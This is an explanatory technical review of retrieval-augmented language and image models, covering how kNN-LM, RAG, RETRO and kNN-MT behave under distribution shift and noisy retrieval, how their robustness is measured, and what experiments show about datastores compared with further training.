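# Retrieval-augmented models under distribution shift and noisy inputs

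## What is a retrieval-augmented model, and how is its robustness measured?

A retrieval-augmented model is a machine-learning model that looks up stored examples or documents each time it makes a prediction. An ordinary neural network uses only its weights, the numbers set during training, and what it can answer from those weights alone is called parametric knowledge. Retrieval adds an outside collection that the operators can extend, correct or replace without retraining the network. The most familiar example is a chatbot that searches the web before it replies, but researchers have also tried retrieval in translation, image classification and prediction from tables.

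A retrieval-augmented model has a datastore, which is the collection it searches, a retriever, which selects items from the datastore for a given input, and a reader, which is the model that produces the answer from the input and the retrieved items. Most retrievers compare vectors, or lists of numbers. A neural network converts the input and every stored item into vectors, with similar texts getting similar vectors, and the retriever returns the items whose vectors are closest to the input's. Older retrievers such as BM25, a keyword-matching formula, instead score items by the words they share with the input, and are still used.

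A model is robust to the extent that its performance holds up when the data, the labels or the evidence differ from those in training. Retrieval might help because a fact that appeared twice in the training text may have left hardly any trace in the weights, yet one stored copy is enough to retrieve it. But retrieval also exposes the model to errors in the collection it searches and to mistakes by the retriever. Whether it helps or hurts overall depends a good deal on how the model uses the retrieved material to make its prediction.

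### Mixing in the nearest neighbours: kNN-LM

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) ran a trained language model once over a collection of text without changing its weights. At every position they stored a key, which is the vector of 1,024 numbers that the network's last layer computes for the preceding words, and a value, which is the word that came next. For WikiText-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, this produced a datastore of 103 million key-value pairs.

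To predict a new word, the network computes the same kind of vector for the new context, and the retriever fetches the stored keys nearest to it, 1,024 of them in these experiments. Each neighbour then votes for its stored word, and close neighbours count for more. If neighbour i lies at distance d_i, its vote weighs exp(−d_i), and dividing by the total turns the votes into probabilities (a softmax over negative distances):

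p_kNN(y | x) = [sum of exp(−d_i) over the neighbours whose stored word is y] ÷ [sum of exp(−d_i) over all the neighbours]

A word that no neighbour supports gets zero. The last step mixes this distribution with the network's own:

p(y | x) = λ·p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(y | x)

Experimenters tune the mixing weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, on held-out text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the test text resembled the training text, and 0.65 when it came from a new domain, where the model's own predictions were less reliable.

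Suppose the network gives the right word a probability of only 0.05, and the retriever returns four neighbours. Two of them, at distances 0.5 and 1, support the right word, with votes of 0.61 and 0.37. The other two, at distances 1 and 2, support other words, with votes of 0.37 and 0.14. The right word gets about 0.97 of the 1.48 total votes, a share of 0.66. Now suppose the network gives the right word a probability of 0.6, but all four neighbours support other words.

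| Case | Network alone | Neighbours alone | Mixture at λ = 0.25 | Mixture at λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours mostly right | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Neighbours all wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The setting of λ that helps most when the neighbours are good therefore does the most harm when they are bad. That harm is limited, because the right word keeps at least (1 − λ) of the probability that the network gave it, whatever the retriever returns. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Given the limit on lost probability, even a useless datastore can multiply the network's perplexity by at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.33 at λ = 0.25 and 2.86 at λ = 0.65.

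Real cases can be as lopsided as the invented one. In a passage about a New Zealand rugby team that had "made a significant impact on the", the network gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The neighbours gave it 0.998, almost entirely because of one training sentence about the team's captain. At λ = 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.34. Khandelwal and colleagues report that the method helped most with rare patterns of this sort: names, facts and near-duplicate sentences.

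In one experiment, storing the training text in a datastore helped more than memorising it in a network's weights. The datastore improved validation perplexity by 1.9. A second network, trained until it predicted every training word perfectly, improved it by only 0.1 when mixed with the original network in place of the retrieved neighbours.

### Summing over passages: RAG

The name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. It now covers any system that generates text from an input together with retrieved passages, but the original was a specific probabilistic model. Its datastore was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. The retriever used one network to encode the question and another to encode the passages, took the product of the two vectors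 as the relevance score, and turned the scores into probabilities. The reader was BART, a text-generating network with 400 million parameters, which received the question and one passage joined together. The model did this for each of the top few passages and added up the results:

p(answer | input) ≈ sum over passages of p(passage | input) · p(answer | input, passage)

Suppose the retriever gives two passages probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reader would produce the right answer with probability 0.8 from the first and 0.1 from the second. The model's overall probability of answering correctly is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the retriever swapped the two passages' probabilities, the total would fall to 0.31 with the same reader.

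Lewis and colleagues built two versions. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole answer from each passage and then sums over the passages, as in the formula above, while RAG-Token sums at every token (a word or a piece of one), so different passages can support different parts of an answer. In both versions, they trained the reader and the question encoder together, without labels showing which passage was the right one. A passage gained weight if it made the correct answer more likely. They started with a retriever that had already been trained to find passages that contain answers.

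A RAG model's reader interprets the retrieved passages, whereas a kNN-LM only counts votes from its retrieved neighbors. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the RAG model correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Unlike the kNN-LM formula, the RAG formula does not limit how much damage bad retrieval can do, because every term in its sum depends on a retrieved passage and no fixed share of the probability is reserved for the answer the network would have given without one.

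### Attention and prompts

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which builds retrieval into the network. RETRO fetches similar passages for each 64-token chunk of text, and some of its layers attend to them while it predicts what follows. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) proposed the simpler method that became standard, which is to paste the retrieved passages into the prompt of an unmodified model.

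Pasting passages into the prompt is compatible with the original RAG sum. *RA-DIT* (2023) describes a system that puts each passage into its own copy of the prompt, runs the copies in parallel and averages the predictions, weighted by relevance. More often, all the passages share one prompt. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) placed the top three passages before the question, with the best one closest to it. How much a passage counts then depends on how the reader was trained, not on an explicit weight like λ or p(passage | input). *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) warned that models trained without retrieval often make poor use of added context.

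How a model receives the passages also affects the results. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same passages either in the user's message or as the output of a search tool. The tool format helped the Claude models and hurt the GPT and Qwen models.

In the newest systems, the model also decides when and what to search. The survey *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this agentic RAG. The model plans a search, reads the results, and may search again based on what it read. The survey lists the spread of errors from one step to the next among the problems with this approach. A bad passage can now lead to a bad query as well as a bad answer.

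### Where trouble can enter

The input itself may be faulty. A user may misspell a word, a camera may add blur, or an attacker may create an adversarial input by altering the original, usually slightly, to cause the model to make a mistake. With retrieval, a faulty input can cause errors at two stages, first when the retriever fetches the wrong items and then when the reader processes the faulty input itself.

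When a classifier retrieves a mislabelled example to make a prediction, that example counts as a vote for the wrong class. Researchers use the term "label noise" for wrong labels in either the training set or the datastore, which in many systems are the same data.

Retrieval noise covers retrieved items that are irrelevant, misleading or false. Zhou and colleagues mention outdated information, details that do not fit the context, and the same content repeated in other words. Distracting passages are particularly awkward because they concern the subject of the question but lack the answer, and they draw the reader towards a wrong one. Noise can occur even when the datastore is good. An accurate encyclopedia, for example, yields distracting passages whenever the retriever picks the wrong article. In poisoning, by contrast, an attacker plants items in the datastore so that the model gives the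 answers the attacker wants.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is called temporal shift when the passage of time causes the difference. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish natural shifts, for which someone collects new, unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, for which the experimenter adds noise, fog or an adversarial change to existing images. In language, a natural shift might be a move from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about Amazon reviews, an example from *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022).

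These problems need separate tests. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often led to little or no robustness to natural ones. A retrieval-augmented model that copes with typing errors therefore can't be assumed to cope with legal documents.

### Three ways to measure robustness

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, the score on ordinary data minus the score on shifted data. Taori and colleagues give an example of how it can conflict with accuracy. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, a drop of 5 points. Model B scores 90% and 76%, a drop of 14. A is more robust by this measure, but B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data. A model may also have a small drop only because its score on ordinary data was already low.

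Effective robustness tries to separate the two things. It rests on a regularity: across many ordinary models, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on the shifted test closely, and the relation is a straight line once one rescales both accuracies by the logit function, ln(x/(1 − x)). Call the accuracy that the line predicts β. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

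An ordinary model has a ρ near zero. Suppose that models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 70% on the shifted one, and that models that score 90% typically score 82%. Then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B has one of −6 points.

The correction matters because many apparent gains in robustness disappear once it is applied. Awadalla and colleagues applied it to more than 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets, and in many cases the score on the reference dataset alone determined the scores on the others. Models that used methods designed to improve robustness followed the same pattern as the rest. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy under shift, and attributed this to their higher ordinary accuracy rather than their size.

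Distance from the line means little where the line fits the data poorly. Taori and colleagues report fits that range from nearly perfect (r² of 1.00) to rather loose (0.83). *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which works with tabular data, also uses the quality of the fit to test whether the trend holds at all.

A method can raise a model above the line by making it less accurate on both tests. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of video frames, but on the hard frames they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than comparable models without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data with the method minus the accuracy on the same data without it. They say a useful method should be positive on both measures.

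The most common way to measure robustness in the literature on language models is to compare the same model with and without retrieval. Researchers can do this over a whole test set or question by question. Cao and colleagues' no-degradation rate, for example, is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it. *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) tests each model with no passage, with the correct passage and with a distracting one, so that gains from correct passages don't hide losses from distracting ones.

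Comparing a model with and without retrieval on shifted data alone still does not show whether retrieval makes it less brittle. Suppose a model's score falls from 70% to 50% under shift without a datastore, and from 80% to 60% with one. Retrieval adds 10 points on both ordinary and shifted data, so the model is better but just as brittle. If the score with a datastore fell from 72% to 62% instead, retrieval would add only 2 points on ordinary data but would halve the drop, and the claim to robustness would be much stronger. Telling these cases apart requires scores on both ordinary and shifted data, with and without retrieval.

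What counts as "the same model without retrieval" also matters. Setting λ to zero in a kNN-LM recovers the original network exactly, and an unmodified model can be run without the passages in its prompt. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) points out that a RETRO model with retrieval switched off is not truly retrieval-free, because it was trained with retrieval, although Borgeaud and colleagues found that it performed about as well as a retrieval-free model. They also described freezing an existing model and training only the added retrieval layers, so that switching retrieval off restores the original model.

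Some comparisons change the network as well as adding retrieval. The best RAG model of Lewis and colleagues scored 44.5 on Natural Questions, while T5-11B, a much larger network that answered from its weights, scored 34.5. Retrieval is only one of the differences between the two systems that could affect this gap. Their fact-checking experiment is easier to interpret because it tested BART with and without retrieval. BART correctly classified 64.0% of claims as supported, refuted or undecidable without retrieval, and 72.5% with it.

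### The datastore confound

Even a careful comparison of a model with and without retrieval can mislead if the datastore contains data that the model without retrieval never had. When Khandelwal and colleagues moved their Wikipedia-trained model to books, they built its datastore from the training portion of the book collection, and perplexity fell by 14 points. The model without retrieval had no access to those books, so the improvement could have come from the lookup or simply from the extra data.

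For someone who has documents from the new domain but no budget for training, it hardly matters whether the gain comes from retrieval or from the added data, since a datastore lets them use the documents without training. The claim that retrieval itself helps a model cope with unfamiliar data is stronger. To support it, one would want either a comparison with a model that received the same documents another way, such as through further training, or a test with a datastore that held only the original training data. The main WikiText-103 experiment used that second kind of datastore, and test perplexity still fell from 18.65 to 16.12. This gain came from the lookup, because no new data was added. However, the test text came from the same distribution as the training text, so the result is not evidence that retrieval helps under distribution shift.

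Effective robustness has the same problem. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned ones, using the same shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline was accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on a YFCC test set. In each case, the group that looked more robust had not trained on the baseline's data, so its baseline score was low and the shifted accuracy predicted from that score was easy to exceed.

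They propose predicting shifted accuracy from both baselines together, which means fitting a plane instead of a line. In a parallel comparison on small images, the ImageNet-trained models' advantage on one shifted test shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6. A datastore is in effect additional training data, so by the same reasoning a retrieval-augmented model should have a baseline test drawn from the kind of data in its datastore. If the datastore comes from the test domain, however, that baseline is the shifted test itself, so there is no shift left to measure for this model.

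The confound is worst when the datastore contains test text. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents before they evaluated RETRO. But when they enlarged the datastore from Wikipedia (4 billion tokens) to their full collection (about 1.8 trillion), test perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 18.97 to 3.92, partly, they thought, because the filter had missed some overlapping text. So for each 64-token chunk of test text, they measured the longest run of tokens shared with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and they scored the model separately on chunks with little overlap. RETRO benefited more from overlap than an ordinary model did, but it kept an advantage on chunks that shared no more than 8 consecutive tokens. They concluded that leakage accounted for only a modest fraction of the gains.

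*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) reimplements RETRO to investigate where its gains come from. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* describes copying as the easiest way for such a model to produce the next token. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) reports that it remains unclear how much overlap between the input and its retrieved neighbours is desirable, and raises the possibility that training with very similar neighbours teaches a model to depend on them too heavily.

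For models that search the live web, the datastore is the web itself, including published benchmarks and their answer keys. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found some contamination in every benchmark it examined. Answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, could be found online. The paper recommends sandboxes that block access to benchmark material, complete logs of what an agent searched for and read, and unpublished test questions.

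## Does retrieval help on text and images unlike the training data?

Retrieval can help a great deal on unfamiliar data, but how much it helps depends mostly on what the datastore contains. This may be the model's own training data, data from the test domain, or a broad collection covering many domains. Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried all three in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, using the same network and tests.

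kNN-MT applies kNN-LM to translation. Each key represents the source sentence and the translation so far, and the value is the next word. The network comes from the system that won a 2019 competition in translating German news into English, and the tests covered five other kinds of text. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Datastore | Medical | Law | IT | Koran | Subtitles | Average |
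|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.91 | 45.71 | 37.98 | 16.30 | 29.21 | 33.82 |
| The network's own training data | 40.22 | 46.74 | 40.27 | 17.99 | 29.23 | 34.89 |
| Data from the test domain | 54.35 | 61.78 | 45.82 | 19.45 | 31.73 | 42.63 |
| News and all five domains together | 54.54 | 61.11 | 48.63 | 19.22 | 31.70 | 43.04 |

Retrieving from the network's own training data added 1.1 points on average, while retrieving from test-domain data added 8.8. The 9.2-point average gain that the paper reports is for a datastore combining the two. Nearly all of the improvement came with examples the network had never trained on, so the datastore confound applies here too, because retrieval and the new data were introduced together.

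### Searching the model's own training data

Even a gain of 1.1 points is surprising, because the network had already trained on every stored example. Retrieving such examples helps somewhat more on text that resembles the training data. The translation network gained 1.5 points on news, and kNN-LM's perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 18.65 to 16.12.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) studies the method's components on WikiText-103 with a 268-million-parameter network. Retrieval from the network's training text lowered its perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17.

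Xu and colleagues estimate that 55% of that gain can be recovered without a datastore. kNN-LM searches with a vector from partway through the network's last layer, whereas the network predicts from the vector at the end of that layer. They removed the datastore and trained a second output layer to predict the next word from the midway vector, with the rest of the network frozen. This second predictor had a perplexity of 22.58, worse than the original's, but mixing the two brought perplexity down to 20.35. Presumably the two predictors make partly different mistakes, so mixing them cancels some out. When the datastore used the end-of-layer vector instead, the same one the network predicts from, perplexity fell only to between 20.7 and 21.1.

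Inexact search unexpectedly accounts for another part of kNN-LM's improvement. Comparing a context with 150 million stored vectors is slow, so kNN-LM uses a faster search that sometimes misses the true nearest neighbours and misjudges their distances. Exact search with exact distances gave a worse perplexity, 19.74. Xu and colleagues suspect that exact search overfits because the stored examples are the same ones the network trained on, and that small errors in the search prevent this.

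They also found that results depend on the temperature T, which controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. A neighbour at distance d gets weight exp(−d/T), so one at distance 0.5 gets 4.5 times the weight of one at distance 2 when T = 1, but only 1.2 times when T = 10. In some set-ups, leaving the temperature at 1 worsened perplexity by up to 3.7%.

None of the substitutes for the datastore matched its full gain. Giving each word several trained vectors instead of one gave about half the improvement that retrieval did, and adding more vectors per word brought no consistent benefit. Adding a second network that had overfitted the training text did not help. The earlier kNN-LM experiment had a similar result with a network that had memorised its training data.

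A good part of the gain from retrieving a model's own training data therefore comes from the same network predicting better without new information. This is consistent with the small effect in translation outside news, because a datastore of news contains few medical or legal phrases to retrieve.

Retrieval seems to help more with languages that are underrepresented in the training data. Khandelwal and colleagues also tested a multilingual translation model on 17 language pairs, each with a datastore of its own training examples. Retrieval raised scores by 1.4 points on average, with gains of 1.9 for translation out of English and 1.2 for translation into English, the most frequent language in the training data. The researchers infer that retrieval is particularly useful for languages the network has learned less well. All of these languages were in the training data, though, so the result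 doesn't show whether retrieval helps in a new domain.

### Searching data from the test domain

Later work on domain shift most often builds on an experiment in the original kNN-LM paper. Khandelwal and colleagues trained one network on 2.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another of the same design on a collection of books, then tested both on whole held-out books.

| Network trained on | Datastore | Perplexity on books |
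|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 34.84 |
| Wikipedia | Books | 20.47 |
| Books | None | 11.89 |
| Books | Books | 10.89 |

The books datastore lowered the Wikipedia network's perplexity by 14 points. (The 23 points given in the paper's caption is the gap between the Wikipedia network without the datastore and the network trained on books.) The best λ, which is the neighbours' weight in the final prediction, was 0.65 for this test instead of 0.25. The adapted network's perplexity was still much higher than that of the network trained on books.

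The last row of the table gives a stricter comparison, because both networks use the same datastore and test. Retrieval cut perplexity by 41% for the Wikipedia network and by 8% for the books network. The Wikipedia network's perplexity was 2.9 times the books network's without retrieval and 1.9 times with it, so the datastore made the choice of training data matter less. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the lookup, because only the books network had already seen the stored books in training.

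Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment of this kind, prompted by the dispute over copyright. In *SILO Language Models*, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter network only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put copyrighted and private text in a datastore, from which the text's owners could have it deleted. Code made up 59% of the training text and legal documents 27%, so news, novels and emails were unlike most of the training data. They compared the network with Pythia, which is similar in size but was trained on the Pile, a far more varied collection.

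The main experiments gave each test domain its own datastore, built from that domain's training data, although the abstract calls the datastore "more general". Across eight unfamiliar domains, average perplexity was 19.0 without retrieval, 12.0 with kNN-LM and 16.9 with a retrieved block of text in the prompt. Pythia without retrieval scored 11.3, so kNN-LM closed 91% of the gap to Pythia and the prompt method closed 27%.

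Results varied widely around the average. kNN-LM matched or beat Pythia on code, news, emails and clinical notes, but closed only about half the gap with Pythia on Wikipedia and grant abstracts, and 28% of it on books. On clinical notes, perplexity fell from 19.0 to 6.6, compared with Pythia's 13.1, which raises the average. The Pile contains no clinical notes, so the datastore supplied text that neither network had trained on. Clinical notes, emails and news also repeat a lot of stock phrasing, which may be why storing earlier examples helped so much.

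Min and colleagues then swapped parts between the two networks to find out which ones the shift had damaged. Replacing their network's next-word predictions with Pythia's lowered perplexity considerably, but replacing its lookup vectors made much less difference. A network's vectors seem to remain useful for matching similar unfamiliar contexts even when its predictions of what follows them are no longer good. This is the best mechanistic reason to expect nearest-neighbour prediction to withstand a change of domain. It also explains why the prompt method did worse, since the retrieved text has to pass through the part of the network that the shift has damaged. However, the comparison used a small network that received a single retrieved block, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that now read passages in their prompts.

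Retrieval helped much more in one test when the datastore held closely related text. Min and colleagues tested their network on each of the seven Harry Potter novels in turn, using a datastore of about a billion tokens of books. Average perplexity was 17.4 without retrieval. It fell to 16.5 with a datastore that contained no Harry Potter, and to 12.9 with one that included the other six novels. Four-fifths of the gain therefore depended on six books by the same author about the same characters. This result suits the paper's copyright purpose, because it shows that removing an author's books removes most of their effect. It is less encouraging about robustness, since users with a truly new kind of text will seldom have such similar text in the datastore.

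### A datastore or further training?

Several studies have compared storing a set of documents with training on the same documents, and the results are mixed.

In an early comparison with no change of domain, searching stored text worked better than training on it. Khandelwal and colleagues trained one network on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and another on about 3 billion, and their perplexities were 19.59 and 15.17. When the first network searched the 3 billion tokens instead of training on them, it reached 13.73, and a datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the second network. On books, training worked better. A network trained on books reached 11.89, while a network trained on Wikipedia that searched a datastore of books reached 20.47. That network had not learned to represent books, yet it still supplied a third of every prediction. In the Wikipedia comparison, the lookup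 could build on a network that had already learned to represent the right kind of text.

In practice, the more common choice is between storing the documents and lightly retraining an existing model. *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara, 2022) compared the two, using the same domain text for both, on a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. The retraining method was adapter tuning, which inserts small new layers (0.7% extra parameters here) and trains only those.

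| Test text | Domain tokens (millions) | GPT-2 alone | Domain datastore | Adapter tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (XL-Sum) | 100.0 | 24.87 | 19.39 | 21.84 | 18.12 |
| News (XSum) | 99.5 | 22.45 | 17.01 | 18.95 | 15.30 |
| Scientific papers | 77.3 | 56.83 | 24.38 | 24.97 | 17.81 |
| Government reports | 10.5 | 19.32 | 14.87 | 14.72 | 13.08 |
| Literature | 4.5 | 21.15 | 20.60 | 20.45 | 20.22 |
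| Science questions | 1.0 | 22.15 | 14.71 | 16.09 | 12.88 |
| Conversations | 0.4 | 46.86 | 39.99 | 32.26 | 31.48 |

The datastore did better than tuning in four of the seven domains. Tuning won the other three, but two of those wins were by less than 0.2 points. Its only clear win was on conversations, where the datastore was smallest. The datastore for science questions was barely larger, yet it beat tuning, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Using both worked better than using either alone in all seven domains, which suggests that the stored examples and the retrained layers captured different things. On scientific papers, the combination lowered perplexity from about 24.5 to 17.8.

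These results are stronger evidence for retrieval than the books experiment. The tuned model and the model with a datastore had the same documents, so extra data cannot explain why the datastore sometimes did better, or why adding it to a tuned model always helped. The weakness of the comparison is that adapter tuning is a light form of training, and retraining the whole network on the 100 million tokens might have worked better.

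Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-Adapter*, compared retrieval with tuning the whole of GPT-2. They observed that the network predicts some words better than the neighbours do and others worse, so their method learns a separate λ for each of the 50,257 items in the vocabulary instead of using one for every prediction. On a test set of books, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.22, ordinary kNN-LM lowered it to 12.49, and the learned weights lowered it to 10.35. Words common in GPT-2's training data tended to get a lower λ, which makes sense if the network already predicts them well.

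The method did as well as full fine-tuning or better with fewer than 10,000 training tokens, while fine-tuning seemed to do better above a million. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method suits cases with little data. But these counts include only the tokens used for training. The datastore, made from 100,000 sentences of books, was apparently available in full at every training size, while the model fine-tuned on 10,000 tokens had no comparable source of data. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model with a well-filled datastore needs very little training to use it well.

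In translation, kNN-MT also outscored systems that other researchers had trained on the same five domains. With the combined datastore it averaged 43.0 BLEU, against 41.3 for the best of those systems. The comparison was uneven, however, because the kNN-MT network had already trained on over 10 billion tokens of extra machine-translated text before it was given a datastore. On the Koran, for which the domain datastore held only 450,000 tokens, the best domain-trained system scored more than 2 points higher than kNN-MT. kNN-MT avoids domain training, but translation was about a hundred times slower with a datastore of billions of entries.

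### Broad collections

Using a domain-specific datastore requires knowing in advance which domain the inputs will come from. A broad datastore would remove that requirement, provided that the retriever can find the relevant part and the rest doesn't make the model's output worse.

kNN-MT gives a favourable answer to both. Its combined datastore held nearly a billion tokens, most of them news, and IT texts made up about 0.3% of it. The score on IT nevertheless rose from 45.8 with the IT datastore to 48.6 with the combined one, and the other domains hardly changed. The test domains were all represented in the collection, so this shows that a retriever can find a needle that somebody has put in the haystack.

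Gains are usually small when the datastore has no text from the test domain. Bhardwaj and colleagues also gave GPT-2 a datastore containing only a billion tokens of Wikipedia. Perplexity fell by between 1% and 7% in six of their seven domains, and by 13% on science questions, for which an encyclopedia is an obvious source. Wikipedia was more useful as a supplement to domain text. As the amount of news text in the datastore shrank, the correct next word appeared among the retrieved neighbours much less often, but this share stayed almost level when the model could also search Wikipedia.

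Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a Wikipedia datastore lowered GPT-2's perplexity on books from 20.2 to 14.0, nearly as far as a datastore of books did. A datastore of product reviews lowered it to 17.2, and one of emails to 18.6. It is not clear why Wikipedia helped so much here and so little with the literature in the other study. Huang and colleagues split their books into separate sentences, which leaves the model little context from the book itself, so almost any source of ordinary English may help somewhat.

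*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* describes the largest openly available datastore in this literature. It contains 1.4 trillion tokens, over 80% of them from general web pages and the rest from books, scientific papers, encyclopedias, code, mathematics, medical articles and question-and-answer forums. The researchers added text retrieved from it to the prompts of several model families, and varied its size by sampling from it. Perplexity on web text and scientific papers kept falling as the datastore grew, with no sign of levelling off. With the full datastore, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 had a lower perplexity than the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval.

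Results on question answering depended on the task. On Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 100 billion stored tokens to overtake both the 13-billion-parameter model and the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam that requires more reasoning, a larger datastore helped every model, but no small model overtook a larger one. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, only the weakest model gained much. The paper suggests that these exams call for reasoning more than recall, and that the datastore may lack the right sources, since medical articles made up less than half a percent of it. The answers to the two sets of factual questions come largely from Wikipedia, which the datastore included, so even here the clear gains came where the datastore contained the kind of text the test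 drew on.

*RAG in the Wild* (2025) tested newer models on the same collection and reached less favorable conclusions about retrieval. Retrieval mainly helped the smaller models. No part of the collection was consistently the best to search, and language models were poor at choosing the right part for a given question. Reranking, in which a second, more accurate model reorders the retrieved passages, added little improvement.

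Earlier tests on much smaller models also found that retrieval helps larger models less. In Huang and colleagues' books test, kNN-LM lowered perplexity by 7.7 points for the smallest GPT-2 and by 4.5 points for a version more than six times its size. Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency. The obvious explanation is that a larger network has already learned more of what the datastore contains. Most of the large gains reported so far come from networks with between 100 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so they are not reliable estimates for the far larger models of 2026. A strong model may still gain from an organisation's private documents, or from documents that appeared after its training ended, because its size does not help it know what they contain.

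### Lower perplexity without better text

Most of the evidence so far is about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that a person wrote. People mostly use language models to write new text or answer questions, and better perplexity does not guarantee better results on those tasks.

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) had kNN-LM and its underlying network continue passages. Retrieval did not improve the continuations according to either human judges or automatic measures. On the WikiText-103 test set, retrieval made predictions slightly worse for most words, but improved them so much for a minority that the overall score was still better.

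Perplexity can improve even when most predictions get worse, because it averages log probabilities, and a large gain on one word can outweigh small losses on many. Suppose that, over ten words, retrieval raises the probability of one correct word from 0.001 to 0.25 and lowers that of the other nine from 0.5 to 0.45, which could easily happen with λ = 0.25. The one word contributes a gain of ln(250), or 5.5, and the other nine a total loss of 9 × ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.9. Perplexity falls by 37% even though nine of the ten predictions are worse, and all ten affect the output when the model generates text.

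Wang and colleagues found a second difficulty, which grows with the length of the text. A model that is generating text has to use its own words as the search query. As the text got longer, the predictions from the retrieved neighbours became more spread out, and this happened faster than it did for the network's own predictions. The retrieved predictions were thus least certain where the text had moved furthest from human writing. A domain datastore might work better, since it improves perplexity more and on more words, but their main evidence comes from Wikipedia and does not show whether it would.

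For tasks with a definite answer, how much retrieval helps depends on the task. Min and colleagues tested their network on ten classification tasks from unfamiliar domains. Retrieval raised its average accuracy from 57.0% to 71.1%, about the same as Pythia's 70.8%. Much of the gain came from tasks that involve judging whether a review is favourable, such as Yelp reviews, where accuracy rose from 62.8% to 84.5%. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell slightly, from 56.0% to 55.2%.

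*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found this division across a wider range of tasks. kNN-LM did well on tasks where recognising a pattern in the input is enough, such as judging sentiment, and poorly on questions that require combining several pieces of information. Even when the experimenters made retrieval perfect, the models still failed to reach the right answers. We would expect this from a method that only counts votes, because when an answer has to be worked out from two separate facts, the datastore may not contain any context that continues with it.

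The objection applies less to models that read retrieved passages, since they can at least in principle combine two of them. But it does weaken the hope, encouraged by the perplexity results, that a datastore of good text could make up for training a network on the wrong data. A datastore can supply the vocabulary, names and stock phrases of a new domain, but it barely changes the network's ability to reason about them.

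### Image classifiers under natural shift

Most of the work on images starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns images and texts into comparable vectors. It classifies a photograph by picking the class name whose vector is closest to the photograph's, so it needs no training examples for those classes. Retrieval can supply example images of each class.

Wallingford, Ramanujan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Priming for Sample-Efficient Adaptation*, searched only the data their CLIP-type model had already been trained on, about two billion captioned images. Their method uses the class names or a batch of unlabelled test images to retrieve related training images, then uses those to lightly update the classifier. Accuracy rose by 2.45% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, which tests a natural shift using new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure,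 adapting to the test images raised accuracy by 1.41%.

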